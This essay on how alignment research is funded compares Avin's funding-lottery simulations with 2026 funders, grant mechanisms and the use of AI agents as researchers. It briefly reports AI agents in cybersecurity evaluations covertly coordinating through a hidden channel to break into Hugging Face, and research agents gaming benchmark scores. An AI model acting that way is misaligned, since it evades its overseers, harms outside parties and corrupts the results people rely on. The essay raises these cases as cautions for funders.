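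AI may also be making proposals harder to tell apart. Bulla and Mikula (2026), in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, found that only about 5% of recent Marie Skłodowska-Curie proposals scored below the 70% quality threshold, down from about 20% in earlier years. They conclude that funders should consider lotteries instead of making fine distinctions. But if nearly every proposal passes the quality threshold, having reviewers check proposals before a lottery achieves very little.

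Making proposals easier to write might not save anyone time. In the contest model, if AI halved the effort needed to write every proposal, applicants would write stronger proposals until they were giving up as much science as before. In Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*, Wilsdon and Rees argue that funders should pay less attention to proposals and more to researchers and their previous work. Previous work would be harder to fake, but relying on it would be worse for newcomers, who supply most of the variety in Avin's model.

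### How Avin would run a lottery

Avin's 2018 policy paper recommends a lottery that keeps some expert judgement. Applicants would need only the minimum skills for research in the area, and would submit short proposals. Panels would rate each proposal's merit as high, medium, low or unknown. The funder would support the high-merit proposals (about 10%), reject the low-merit ones (50–60%) and draw lots among the rest.

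This differs from the triage rule in the simulations, where the half of the money awarded by lottery goes only to projects reviewers can't judge. Putting familiar, middling projects into the same draw makes the scheme easier to defend but leaves less money for exploration. Australia's experience suggests that short proposals alone may not save much time.

Avin follows the statistician Conall Boyle on fairness. Boyle argued that a selection process should waste little of applicants' effort, avoid bias and corruption, and not distinguish between people whose scores differ by less than the margin of error. His critics replied that even an imperfect test picks the better candidate more often than a draw does. Avin accepts this for random errors, but thinks reviewers may also make systematic ones, such as marking down unorthodox work. The critics still seem right about proposals that reviewers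 can assess reasonably well, which is a reason to keep those out of the draw.

Avin suggests that the funder keep the public's trust by holding the draw in public, letting outsiders inspect the method, and explaining that uncertainty in research is unavoidable. Applicants might submit careless proposals and waste the money if they won, so the funder would ask for annual reports and make occasional spot checks. It would tell rejected applicants which past projects had led the panel to rate their proposals poorly.

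Avin thinks lotteries suit projects that last one to seven years and cost up to a few million dollars a year, but wouldn't use them everywhere. A project as large as the Human Genome Project needs steady support and could be left half finished if it had to keep winning draws. Lotteries also don't suit urgent work with a narrow goal, such as research during an epidemic, because there is little time to explore, though they might be a quick way to choose between nearly equal approaches. In a field that experts have already explored thoroughly, they can pick the best projects themselves. Some work depends on a rare skill or on the researcher's reputation, so a draw that ignored who was applying would often pick the wrong person.

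## How is alignment research funded in 2026, and which of the model's rules does that resemble?

Most philanthropic money for alignment research comes from funders whose staff look for projects themselves. This most closely resembles the best-visible rule in Avin's model, except that staff can seek out unfamiliar work, while the simulated funder can only choose among applicants. A much smaller amount goes through open applications, and several of the funders that take them let one person decide a grant. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of the main funders, mentions no lottery.

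Manifund, an online platform for making grants, last updated the bulletin on 1 November. The bulletin covers all of AI safety, including policy and security, so its totals are larger than the funding for alignment research alone.

### Who gives how much

| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 | Number of grants | How people get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | 232 in 2025, averaging $1.8 million | Staff find most grantees; some open calls |
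| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | 115 in the 2026 main round, averaging $550,000 | Rolling application |
| Lightcone Commons | $45 million | First round decided this autumn | Rolling application, or an evaluator's recommendation |
| BlueDot Impact | $11 million | 1,276 by November, averaging $7,000 | Short online forms |
| Manifund | $8 million | About 167 projects by November, averaging $42,000 | Public proposal |
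| Transformative AI Fund | $4 million, including its predecessor | 13 from its predecessor, none of its own published by November | Rolling application |

Manifund's estimates of 2026 giving by 13 funders add up to $1.85 billion. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) accounts for 54% of this. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

Six of the 13 take general applications: the last five in the table and the GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin. Together they expect to give $142 million, or 8% of the total. Coefficient announced a larger amount this year, $160 million, in a single grant to an organisation called Resolution.

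These shares are rough, because the estimates mix budgets, stated hopes and Manifund's own extrapolations. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general. If only $700 million of it went to AI, Coefficient's share would be 45%. The OpenAI Foundation's estimated $250 million is also uncertain, since the foundation hadn't published a list of its AI safety grants by November. If that $250 million were excluded and Coefficient's full $1 billion counted, Coefficient's share would be 62%.

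Manifund also counts some money twice. Coefficient supports BlueDot, another fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, and most of the Transformative AI Fund's $4 million is money that its predecessor set aside to distribute mainly through Lightcone Commons. Even if all the money from BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund were double-counted, the total would fall by only $23 million. Coefficient's share would hardly change, and the combined share of funders that take general applications would fall to 6.5%.

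That share understates how open the system is, because Coefficient also accepts applications through open calls for training programmes, events and similar work. In September it invited founders to propose new AI safety organisations, offering from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

### Looking for people to fund

When staff lead the search, they first decide which problems are neglected, mostly by reading and talking to researchers. They then look for somebody to work on one of them, perhaps by persuading a founder to start an organisation or asking an existing grantee to take on something new. They help shape the plan and budget, then write a recommendation for the senior people who approve grants. Macroscopic and Astralis, which each expect to give about $100 million this year, also find most of their grantees themselves.

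In Avin's model, a funder can learn about an area only by paying someone to work there. Staff at real funders can spend a week investigating an area before they fund it, which brings them closer to deliberate exploration, a policy the landscape models don't include.

A funder can also influence where newcomers start. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered around $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. Newcomers in the model start on random squares, but a call like this attracts them to a region the funder already considers important.

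Coefficient's staff have sometimes funded small, unproven work. In 2019 they gave $250,000 to a student side project to prepare software engineers for AI safety careers. It became MATS, a fellowship that now trains around 100 people at a time. Like zur Hausen's virus, this example was picked after it had succeeded, so it can't be used to estimate how often the staff fund such work or how often it succeeds.

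Lack of staff time limits how many proposals grantmakers can evaluate properly. In late 2025, Coefficient's technical safety team had three grant investigators handling more than $140 million a year. By one former grantmaker's account, Coefficient rejected some promising proposals, or left them waiting, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. In those cases it acted much like the best-visible rule, since it passed over proposals without anyone deciding that they were bad.

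Scarce staff time also favours large grants. BlueDot's smallest type of grant averages about $3,000, and Coefficient would have to make more than 330,000 grants of that size to spend a billion dollars.

In Avin's simulations, the rules with the highest renewal rates had the lowest totals, so it would help to know how often the large funders renew their grants. Researchers could probably estimate this from Trace, a Manifund database of more than 4,900 AI safety grants.

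### How separate opinions become grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) relies on part-time evaluators, whom it calls recommenders. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded it since 2019, and Moskovitz joined as a second funder this year. Its procedure, the S-process, turns the recommenders' opinions into grants without requiring them to agree. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes the main steps:

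1. For each application, a recommender specifies a *marginal utility function*, which gives the value of the next dollar depending on how much the project already has.
2. The recommenders discuss the applications and adjust their functions.
3. The funder specifies similar functions for the recommenders, to express how much it values letting each of them direct the next dollar.
4. Software uses all these functions to simulate many ways of delegating the money.
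5. The funder makes final adjustments and settles the amounts.

Suppose a recommender thinks the next dollar is worth $10 - x/20$ to project A and $6 - x/50$ to project B, where $x$ is how many thousands of dollars the project already has. If the recommender has $100,000 to direct, the first $80,000 goes to A, because until then A's next dollar is worth more than 6. The recommender then divides the rest so that the two values fall together:

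$$10-\frac{x_A}{20}=6-\frac{x_B}{50}, \qquad x_A+x_B=100.$$

A ends up with about $86,000 and B with about $14,000.

Lightcone Commons, a platform launched in July, has adapted the S-process to combine the choices of larger numbers of funders. The platform's *The commons without the tragedy* gives its two basic principles: people fund what they value most, and those who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their money.

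As an invented example, suppose Ana and Ben can each direct $150,000, and each of four projects needs exactly $100,000.

| Project | Ana's rating | Ben's rating | Average | Grant when each directs a budget | Grant from a panel that ranks averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 9 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 4.5 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| C | 1 | 7 | 4 | $100,000 | $0 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 | $0 | $100,000 |

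Ana and Ben both want A, so they pay $50,000 each. Ana spends the rest of her money on B, and Ben spends his on C. A panel that ranked by average score would have funded D instead of C, although neither Ana nor Ben is excited about D.

Each recommender therefore has something like a golden ticket, limited by a budget. Wang found that a lone reviewer's enthusiasm was no better a guide than chance, which is a reason for caution here. But people directing limited money may think harder than reviewers who only fill in a score.

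SFF partly hedges against this by including a "synthetic mean recommender", a simulated participant that values each project at the average of everyone else's valuations. This recommender accounted for $10.4 million of the $63.1 million recommended in the 2026 main round. If SFF followed up on how the grants turned out, it could compare the average with individual judgement on real projects.

In landscape terms, the S-process is like having several best-visible funders who know different parts of the grid. If each of 12 recommenders could judge a different random tenth of it, together they could judge

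$$1-0.9^{12}\approx 72\%.$$

If they all knew the same tenth, adding more of them wouldn't reveal anything new. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) used 12 recommenders in 2026, but funders share some evaluators, so there are fewer independent opinions across them than it seems. For example, Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz appear in the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* and also evaluate applications for Lightcone Commons. So does the head of the Transformative AI Fund.

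The results also depend heavily on whom the funders trust. SFF divided its 2026 recommenders into three tracks and expected the "Freedom Track" to direct $2–4 million. It directed $31.2 million, almost half of the total.

Even a recommender's support didn't guarantee a grant. In September, the head of the company that runs SFF's process acknowledged that the company hadn't facilitated some grants that evaluators recommended. It now consults a panel of outside organisations on disputed cases. The panel has no veto, but the more weight the company gives its objections, the harder it will be for one recommender to get an unpopular project funded.

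### Giving one person a budget

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) main rounds take months, so it also makes faster *speculation grants* between rounds. About 40 "speculators" each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for these grants. SFF says an applicant needs one to be guaranteed consideration in the next main round. More than 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had received one, so speculators also act as gatekeepers for the main rounds.

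An unusual project has a better chance of being funded when it needs only one supporter. Suppose 40 speculators read an application and each has a 5% chance of liking it. If their opinions are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one likes it. But if their tastes are so similar that they amount to only five independent opinions, the chance falls to 23%.

Lightcone Commons has a similar arrangement, in which funders give budgets to invited "direct grantors". If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the project then wins $50,000 in the next round, $10,000 of that goes back into the grantor's budget and the project gets the other $40,000. If the project wins nothing, the grantor's budget stays $10,000 smaller. This lets projects start sooner, but it probably encourages grantors to choose projects the evaluators will like. A grantor who backs ideas the evaluators don't understand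 will run out of money faster, unless a funder tops up the budget.

Regranting skips the later round. A donor gives several people separate budgets, and each can make grants alone. On Manifund, applicants post proposals publicly, and regrantors or other donors can fund them within days. The platform moved about $7 million in the first ten months of 2026.

Neither speculation grants nor regranting reproduces the random half of the triage rule. A regrantor can support a project that baffles everyone else, but only if the regrantor finds it convincing. Both methods have an advantage over a random draw, because a regrantor can meet a stranger, ask for evidence or offer a small first grant. In the model's terms, regrantors can improve their vision before deciding. However, they may also just fund people they already know.

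### Small grants, quickly

BlueDot Impact began by running AI safety courses and started making grants on a large scale this year. By November it had made 1,181 Rapid Grants, averaging about $3,000. The application takes around 15 minutes, and decisions take five days on average. With such a short application, applicants can't waste much effort, even if most are rejected. BlueDot had also made 95 Career Transition Grants, averaging about $59,000, to people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. In September, Coefficient handed its own career programme over to BlueDot.

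These grants resemble baseline funding in that many people receive fairly small amounts, but they are neither automatic nor steady. That difference matters because equal shares helped in Sakamoto's model by keeping people in the field. A Rapid Grant might pay for computing time or a trip to a conference, but it won't support anyone for long. A typical Career Transition Grant could cover a year's living costs in many places.

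The Long-Term Future Fund shows how fragile this kind of support can be. It specialised in small grants to independent researchers and new projects, and made 100 to 200 of them a year until 2024, but only 20 in 2025. The fund closed in August 2026, and the outgoing managers put this down partly to institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related projects.

Its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, has one full-time employee and started with about $0.9 million. It typically gives $10,000 to $150,000 and aims to reply within six to eight weeks, although it warns applicants that replies may take longer. The number of researchers never falls in Avin's model, but a real fund that nearly stops making grants can drive people out of the field, however well it chooses among applicants.

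### Judging strangers

A $1 million round this summer was a rare attempt to consider applicants outside the usual networks. It was the first run by grantmaking.ai, a public database of AI safety projects, and it offered $5,000 to $50,000 per project. Individuals could apply without an organisation. Manifund lists what each of the three main reviewers was looking for, and one wanted critiques, evaluations and "weird maybe-cool ideas". Most of each application was public, and *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* invited outsiders to comment.

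The round received 581 applications, according to Manifund. The organisers screened out 143, reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 received grants averaging $30,303. The success rate was 5.7%, much lower than the 20% in Avin's model.

At least 58 endorsed projects received no funding. Funding all of them at the average grant size would have cost about $1.8 million more, roughly a thousandth of what the 13 funders expect to give this year. Some may still find money elsewhere, because Lightcone Commons imports applications from grantmaking.ai.

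If the screened-out and endorsed groups don't overlap, reviewers neither excluded nor endorsed another 347 applications, or 60% of the total. Many of these were probably mediocre, and others may only have been hard to judge. The published totals don't separate the two, so it's unclear how much unfamiliar work a triage rule could have drawn from. The organisers published a retrospective in August but hadn't announced a second round by November.

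The blog Astral Codex Ten runs a grants programme that covers much more than AI and is more explicit about this problem. In 2025 it received 654 applications and funded 42. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) tells the unsuccessful applicants that many of them had great ideas, and that evaluators sometimes couldn't assess an idea deeply enough to feel comfortable supporting it. This closely resembles the best-visible rule. It is only the programme's own account and doesn't say how many applications were rejected for this reason, but it is direct evidence that at least some grantmakers turn down ideas they can't judge.

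The same thing could happen on Lightcone Commons, where the application is short and open to almost anyone. Evaluators don't have to read every application and can stick to subjects they know. That should improve their judgements, but a proposal outside everyone's expertise may get no serious assessment.

### When one funder's view becomes the field's

If a single organisation provides over half the money, an agenda its staff don't believe in may struggle to find support. By early 2025, Good Ventures, the foundation through which Tuna and Moskovitz give, had stopped funding several areas, including research on digital sentience and organisations associated with the rationalist community, an intellectual movement that was concerned about AI early on. Those decisions may all have been correct, but many AI safety organisations were getting around 80% of their budgets from Good Ventures, so they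 couldn't easily have survived a wrong one.

It is hard to tell how evenly funders spread money across alignment agendas, because the headline figures cover much broader areas. Coefficient, for instance, reports a single total of $351 million committed in 2025 to technical safety, security and building up the field. Some agendas have their own funds, which can be tiny by comparison. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction from people, gave $132,000 in its first round to eight of more than 100 applicants. It has since paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work.

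New people also tend to enter the field near established researchers. Fellowships such as MATS place them on particular projects or with particular mentors, and Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, treats each project as a clue to the agenda senior researchers are following. This resembles Sakamoto's closed field. Alignment isn't completely closed, since career-change grants bring in people from other professions, but nobody knows what proportion of them arrive with their own agenda.

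Coefficient accepts much of the concern about concentration and has called for more independent funders. It has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. It says this is because outside donors can support things that Good Ventures is badly placed to fund.

Coefficient's other reply is that it lacks staff more than it lacks good projects. Its technical safety team tripled in size while its annual grants rose from $40 million to over $140 million, and the team judged that the impact per dollar stayed about the same. If so, Coefficient hadn't started to run out of good projects it could see. Running out of them is one likely reason the best-visible rule falls behind in the simulations. However, the team was judging grants it had chosen itself, and it is probably too early to know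 what most of those projects will achieve.

Moskovitz has also begun giving money through processes that Coefficient's staff don't control. He is funding $29.0 million of SFF's main round, almost as much as Tallinn, and he contributed to the first round of Lightcone Commons. This makes those two funders more dependent on one donor, but it gives more people a say in how his money is spent. The second effect is probably more important for exploration, because an unfamiliar project's chance of funding depends more on finding someone willing to choose it than on which donor pays.

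The source of the money matters more for whether researchers can stay in the field. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz have a lot of their wealth tied up in AI, as do the OpenAI Foundation and donors who work at the leading AI companies. If those companies lost most of their value, funders with different tastes might all have to cut their grants in the same year.

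## What do the models suggest for alignment agendas and independent researchers?

Avin's simulations show only that a lottery can outperform the particular funding rules it was compared with. A lottery could do that without being very good, so the results alone don't establish that alignment funders should use one.

In *The Peter Principle Revisited* (2010), the physicists Pluchino, Rapisarda and Garofalo simulated office promotions and found that a company could do better by promoting people at random than by promoting its best performers. They assumed that performance in one job doesn't predict performance in the next, which makes a promotion like rerolling a die. Rerolling a six loses 2.5 points on average, rerolling a one gains 2.5, and rerolling a die picked at random changes nothing on average. So random promotion beats promoting the best, but promoting the worst beats both. If performance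 does carry over between jobs, promoting the best wins. Their 2011 follow-up compared random promotion only with promoting the best, which is the worst rule available under their assumption.

Avin's model is more credible. Avin compares the lottery with a rule that real funders might defend, gives reasons for many of his settings, and reports that the ranking can change when reviewers can see further across the landscape. But none of the funders in his model plans which areas to explore, so a philanthropist should probably treat the lottery as a benchmark. Grantmakers who can't beat it should find out why and look for another way to get the same advantage. For example, they could shorten their forms if the lottery wins because applying takes so little time, or deliberately fund a wider range of approaches if it wins because it spreads researchers out.

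### When is chance hard to beat?

Noisy scores alone don't justify a lottery. If all the scores are about equally reliable, the proposal with the highest score is still the best choice. A funder that picks the highest of many noisy scores will usually be disappointed, though, because luck helped raise that score. Smith and Winkler analysed this effect in 2006 and called it the optimizer's curse.

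Matters get more complicated when some scores are less reliable than others, as they may be for unfamiliar work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true quality of proposals averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10. Reviewers' errors have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 5 for familiar proposals and 20 for unfamiliar ones. If everything follows a bell curve, the best estimate of a proposal with score $s$ is

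$$50+\frac{10^2}{10^2+\sigma^2}\,(s-50).$$

A familiar proposal with a score of 70 is then worth about 66, while an unfamiliar one with a score of 90 is worth 58. A funder with one grant to make should choose the familiar proposal. But the unfamiliar one has a 21% chance of being better, and a funder that could test it with a small first grant might want to do that first. A funder that chooses by lottery ignores both these estimates and the value of learning which proposal is better.

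A funder could in principle calculate how much it would learn from each grant and use that to decide what to explore, but the calculation may be too hard in practice. Avin has suggested that a lottery is difficult to improve on under three conditions: the funder doesn't know what other funders are deciding, results take a long time to come back, and people disagree or are deeply uncertain about how to evaluate the options. Alignment research fits the second and third conditions fairly well but fits the first badly.

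### Does alignment research resemble the model?

Alignment research most resembles the models in its lack of feedback, though researchers can measure some alignment failures with public benchmarks, including deception and compliance with harmful requests. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) contrasts these with problems that are hard to supervise, such as overseeing AI systems more capable than their supervisors (scalable oversight) and getting a model to reveal what it knows. An agenda aimed at such problems can run for years without anyone being sure whether it is working, so a funder has little basis for giving all its money to whichever agenda is currently favoured.

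However, weak feedback also makes exploration less valuable. In Avin's model, everyone learns the exact value of a completed project and its neighbours, so the triage rule can follow up what its random grants discover. If nobody can tell good alignment results from bad ones, funders won't know which to follow up. The simulation also counts a project's significance even if nobody uses the result, whereas an alignment solution won't make AI systems safer if their developers don't recognise it. Spreading money across agendas therefore makes most sense when somebody also funds better ways to check results.

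Career changers strengthen the case for a lottery only if they also start work in unfamiliar parts of the research landscape. Nobody has measured how many do, so it is unclear whether alignment's proportion of newcomers is above the roughly one in five at which Sakamoto's lottery matched equal shares.

The most serious mismatch is that a project in Avin's model can be worthless but can't do harm. An alignment project could make AI systems more capable, for example, or let dangerous ones reach the outside world. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) recounts an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations found a hidden way to communicate. They used it to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Evaluations are meant to make AI safer, so a funder can't assume that a project is harmless just because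 its purpose is safety.

Suppose 2% of unfamiliar projects would each do harm $H$, and the rest are worth $V$ on average. Funding them at random is better than funding none only if $0.98V > 0.02H$, which means $H$ must be less than 49 times $V$. A screen that catches four-fifths of the harmful projects and wrongly rejects none of the others raises that limit to 245 times $V$. These numbers are invented, but they show why a harm screen could matter more than the choice between a lottery and a panel.

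Alignment payoffs may also be much more unequal than those in the model, where the hills are smooth and so many good projects lie near the best one. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, at what is now Coefficient Giving, described "hits-based giving" as a way to fund fields with very unequal payoffs. The funder accepts that most of its grants will fail, provided that a few succeed by enough to make up for the rest.

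When a few projects are worth far more than the rest, the case for exploring is stronger, but the case for doing it at random is weaker. If one of 200 unfamiliar proposals is worth 1,000 and the others are worth 1 each, a funder that draws 20 at random has a 10% chance of including the great one and can expect a total of about 120. Twenty conventional projects worth 4 each would yield only 80. The draw is better on average, but nine times out of ten it yields just 20. A grantmaker with enough skill to double the odds of picking the great proposal can expect about 220. Even slight skill is therefore valuable, although Wang's finding that lone enthusiasts did no better than chance is a reason not to assume that any particular grantmaker has it.

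Avin's first condition fails because alignment funders can learn a good deal about one another, for example from Manifund's digest. They also differ in taste. According to Manifund, Jaan Tallinn's priorities include restrictions on AI, such as speed limits and off-switches, alongside more constructive projects.

The simulated funder has to do all the exploring itself, but a small alignment funder can look at what the large ones support and fund something else. The triage rule's even split applies to a whole field's money, so it doesn't follow that every funder should split its own budget that way. A $10 million fund equals about half a percent of what the main AI safety funders expect to give this year, so it could spend everything on unfamiliar agendas and barely change the overall balance.

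### How much time is left?

Avin scored his funders after 50 years. Alignment funders may have far less time before AI systems take over most research. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors said AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. The first forecast leaves less time than Avin's shortest grants, which last two years. The second leaves time for two or three grants of average length.

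The horizon matters because exploration costs money now and pays off later. Suppose exploring an agenda costs $c$, takes $d$ years and has a probability $p$ of success. Success adds $g$ a year until the horizon, $T$ years away. Exploring is worthwhile if

$$pg(T-d)>c.$$

If $c=1$ and $g=1$, both measured in years of ordinary research, and $d=2$ and $p=0.1$, the horizon has to be more than 12 years away for exploring to be worthwhile. With these invented numbers, exploring is barely worthwhile if Erdil's median is right and falls far short if the AI Futures Project is right. Sakamoto's simulations also suggest that shorter horizons favor less exploration, since in closed fields the best policy gave more money to proven performers in the short run than in the long run.

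A short horizon leaves room for some exploration, but it favours projects that produce something within months or could influence what automated researchers work on later. It also makes the cost and speed of exploring much more important, and AI agents are changing both.

### AI agents as cheap explorers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, in which researchers train a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance. A method's score is how much of the gap between the weak model and the strong model's full potential it closes, as a percentage. Two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and reached 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing their findings, and reached 97%. Their 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including model training.

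In the experiment, Anthropic also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these hints, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as much as the humans. They also did much worse when given a detailed workflow. So it helped to vary where the agents started and then leave them alone. Random newcomers add roughly the same kind of variety in Avin's model. But Anthropic chose the starting points on purpose, so this is better evidence for planned variety than for a lottery.

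Chen and colleagues found less benefit from variety. They gave teams of five agents up to 48 hours to reduce each of ten measurable alignment failures in small models. How broadly the agents explored didn't correlate with how well they did. Starting from a human researcher's idea didn't help either, in a comparison of 30 runs with such an idea and 30 without. These findings are compatible with the earlier result if variety matters mainly when agents would otherwise all get stuck in the same place. On a problem with several benchmarks and a shared leaderboard, an agent that keeps improving on its current approach may do well enough.

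Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, excluding the computers that train the models. They paid human researchers $150 an hour. A full run of five agents for 48 hours costs about $960 in AI use, less than the $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time. For all seven failures on which humans submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. But the agents had an advantage, because they could test and revise around 150 methods per failure, while the 28 researchers couldn't revise theirs.

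If agents cut the cost of exploring an idea to a twentieth and the time to three months, the horizon in the inequality above needs to be only nine months away. So a funder who expects to have very little time might still fund a lot of exploration, if agents can do it.

Whether they can depends on the agenda. Anthropic chose a problem with one objective score and warns that most alignment problems are less neat. The agents' best method worked on mathematics and, less well, on coding, but produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems. The agents also tried to game the score. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, on tasks where benchmarks made cheating fairly easy to catch. On problems that nobody knows how to score, people could easily mistake an agent's errors for discoveries.

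Agents may also cover less new ground than you'd expect from their number. Asaria and colleagues cite a study in which only about 200 of 4,000 ideas from language models (5%) weren't duplicates. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares agents' proposals with human papers and reports that agents reach the directions a research community is pursuing, but match people much less on how to study them than on what to study and why. In landscape terms, this looks like thorough searching of known regions. The comparison measures only how well the proposals match what people did, so it doesn't show whether the agents' different approaches are any good.

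Philanthropists will therefore probably find human researchers more valuable on problems where agents have no score to improve. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more promising directions than people to work on them. If agents take over the measurable ones, independent researchers can turn to unfamiliar problems, build benchmarks for them, and check the agents' results. Anthropic expects that checking results could replace coming up with new ideas as the main bottleneck.

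Agents could also test funding rules directly. Asaria and colleagues run a simulated research community called Research City, where a few hundred lead agents compete for computing time and direct thousands of others. They include mavericks, followers, and sceptics who try to refute results. Three AI judges score each proposal for its method, value and boldness, and the design includes a lottery for proposals near the funding line when judges can see applicants' reputations. One small call attracted nearly a hundred proposals, because the agents can write them with almost no effort.

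Nobody can rerun ten years of human science under a different funding rule, but Research City could give the same calls and computing budget to a panel, a lottery, the triage rule and a funder that seeks variety. Asaria and colleagues haven't yet run such a comparison. Exploration that takes few resources also isn't necessarily safe. The agents' first topic was improving the training of language models, and one lab reported matching the usual quality with about 30% less computing, though other labs in the community disagree about the result. Progress of that kind would leave less time for alignment research.

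### Five ways to pay for exploration

The option closest to the triage rule is to reserve money for agendas that reviewers can't judge, screen them for harm, and draw lots among those that pass. No other option on this list can fund an idea that only its author understands. Most of the pool will probably be weak, though, and applicants who can't win on merit will have a reason to make ordinary work sound strange. Avin also warns that radically new proposals may at first look incomprehensible or incompetent, so a strict test of quality could remove the work the money is meant for. Reviewers screening for harm can ask narrower questions, such as whether the project would make AI systems more capable or give agents access to real computer networks.

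Avin also suggests that applicants spend some of their proposal-writing time on something useful to others instead, such as mentoring young researchers. An alignment funder could adapt this by asking applicants to try to reproduce a published result before they enter the lottery. That would discourage mass applications and test basic ability without requiring anyone to understand the applicant's new idea.

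Using lotteries only to break ties is much easier to defend, and it spares grantmakers from arguing over distinctions they can't make. But simulations by Feliciani and colleagues suggest it would change little, and alignment funders that decide applications as they arrive would seldom have a group of equally rated applications to draw from. Funders also wouldn't learn much from comparing winners with losers. If a round like grantmaking.ai's had drawn its 33 winners from its 91 endorsed applicants, a follow-up would reliably detect only differences of about 30 percentage points or more, for example in the share of people still doing research a year later.

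Regranting is fast and lets the person deciding talk to the applicant first, but one mistaken regrantor is enough to fund something dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. If ten regrantors independently consider a harmful project and each has a 5% chance of misjudging it, there is a 40% chance that somebody funds it. Adding a second person who catches 80% of such mistakes reduces this to 8%. The second person should be able to block a grant because it is harmful but not because it is odd, or regranting will lose its main advantage.

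A funder could instead seek variety by listing the agendas, estimating how many people work on each, and looking for someone to take up the neglected ones. Under Kitcher's formula for diminishing returns, with the response rate set at 0.1 as in the earlier example, the first researcher on an untouched agenda adds as much as the twenty-first on a crowded one even if the untouched agenda is only 14% as likely to work. A first researcher on an agenda with a 3% chance of working would therefore add more than a twenty-first on one with a 20% chance.

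However, an agenda may have nobody working on it because it is hopeless. Some agendas also need a whole team before they produce anything, so the formula doesn't apply to them. The funder's list will leave out any agendas its advisers haven't thought of. A lottery among unscreened ideas could fund those, so deliberately funding a variety of agendas works best where people can at least describe the alternatives.

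The last option is to give independent researchers small, steady stipends. Sakamoto's model supports this for fields that few outsiders enter, because people in unpopular areas survive long enough to find something. A 2018 simulation by Pluchino and colleagues offers some further support. When total funding was small, giving everyone the same amount worked better than a lottery, though they counted how many talented people gained, not how much each gained.

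Stipends are less attractive if some researchers are consistently better than others. In *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (2016), Sinatra and colleagues found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to come at any point in their sequence of papers, which is a reason for funders to be patient with individuals. But they also found lasting differences between physicists in how much their papers were cited, so it matters whom funders choose. Their method uses citations ten years after publication, so it can't help a funder choose among people who entered alignment research two years ago.

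### Spending $10 million in two ways

A new fund might have $10 million to spend over three years. Larger funders already support the familiar agendas, so the new fund can act as the reserved share for the whole field. It can instead pay stipends to independent researchers. The figures in both budgets are invented.

| | Unfamiliar agendas | Steady stipends |
|---|---|---|
| Screening, follow-up and administration | $1 million | $1 million |
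| First payments | $5 million for 100 grants of $50,000, drawn by lot after a harm screen | $5.4 million for 90 people, at $20,000 a year for three years |
| Competitive money | $4 million for 20 follow-on grants of $200,000 | $3.6 million for 72 grants of $50,000 |

To judge the first budget, suppose the same $10 million would otherwise buy 200 ordinary grants worth 1 each, a breakthrough is worth 100, and each of the other unfamiliar projects is worth 0.2. The fund then breaks even if 1.8% of its 100 first grants lead to breakthroughs. At 2%, its expected value is about 220, slightly more than the 200 from ordinary grants. But there is a 40% chance of fewer than two breakthroughs, in which case the fund does worse.

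The result depends on how well the fund recognises success and how much harm its projects do. Promising projects need follow-on money, so if the fund recognises only half of the potential breakthroughs, the break-even rate doubles to 3.6%. If one funded project in a hundred does enough harm to cancel the value of about 20 ordinary grants, the advantage at the 2% rate disappears. A fund that can't recognise success or screen out harm shouldn't choose this budget, even if it wants to support unusual ideas.

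In the second budget, 40% of the grant money is competitive, which is the top of the range that did best over the long run in Sakamoto's closed field. A fund that expected to have little time might raise that share to 70% and support 45 people instead of 90. The size of the stipend, $20,000 a year, is a bigger question. If each researcher has no other income and needs the first $15,000 to live on, the stipends pay for $1.35 million of research over three years. Giving the same $5.4 million to 30 people, at $60,000 a year each, would pay for $4.05 million.

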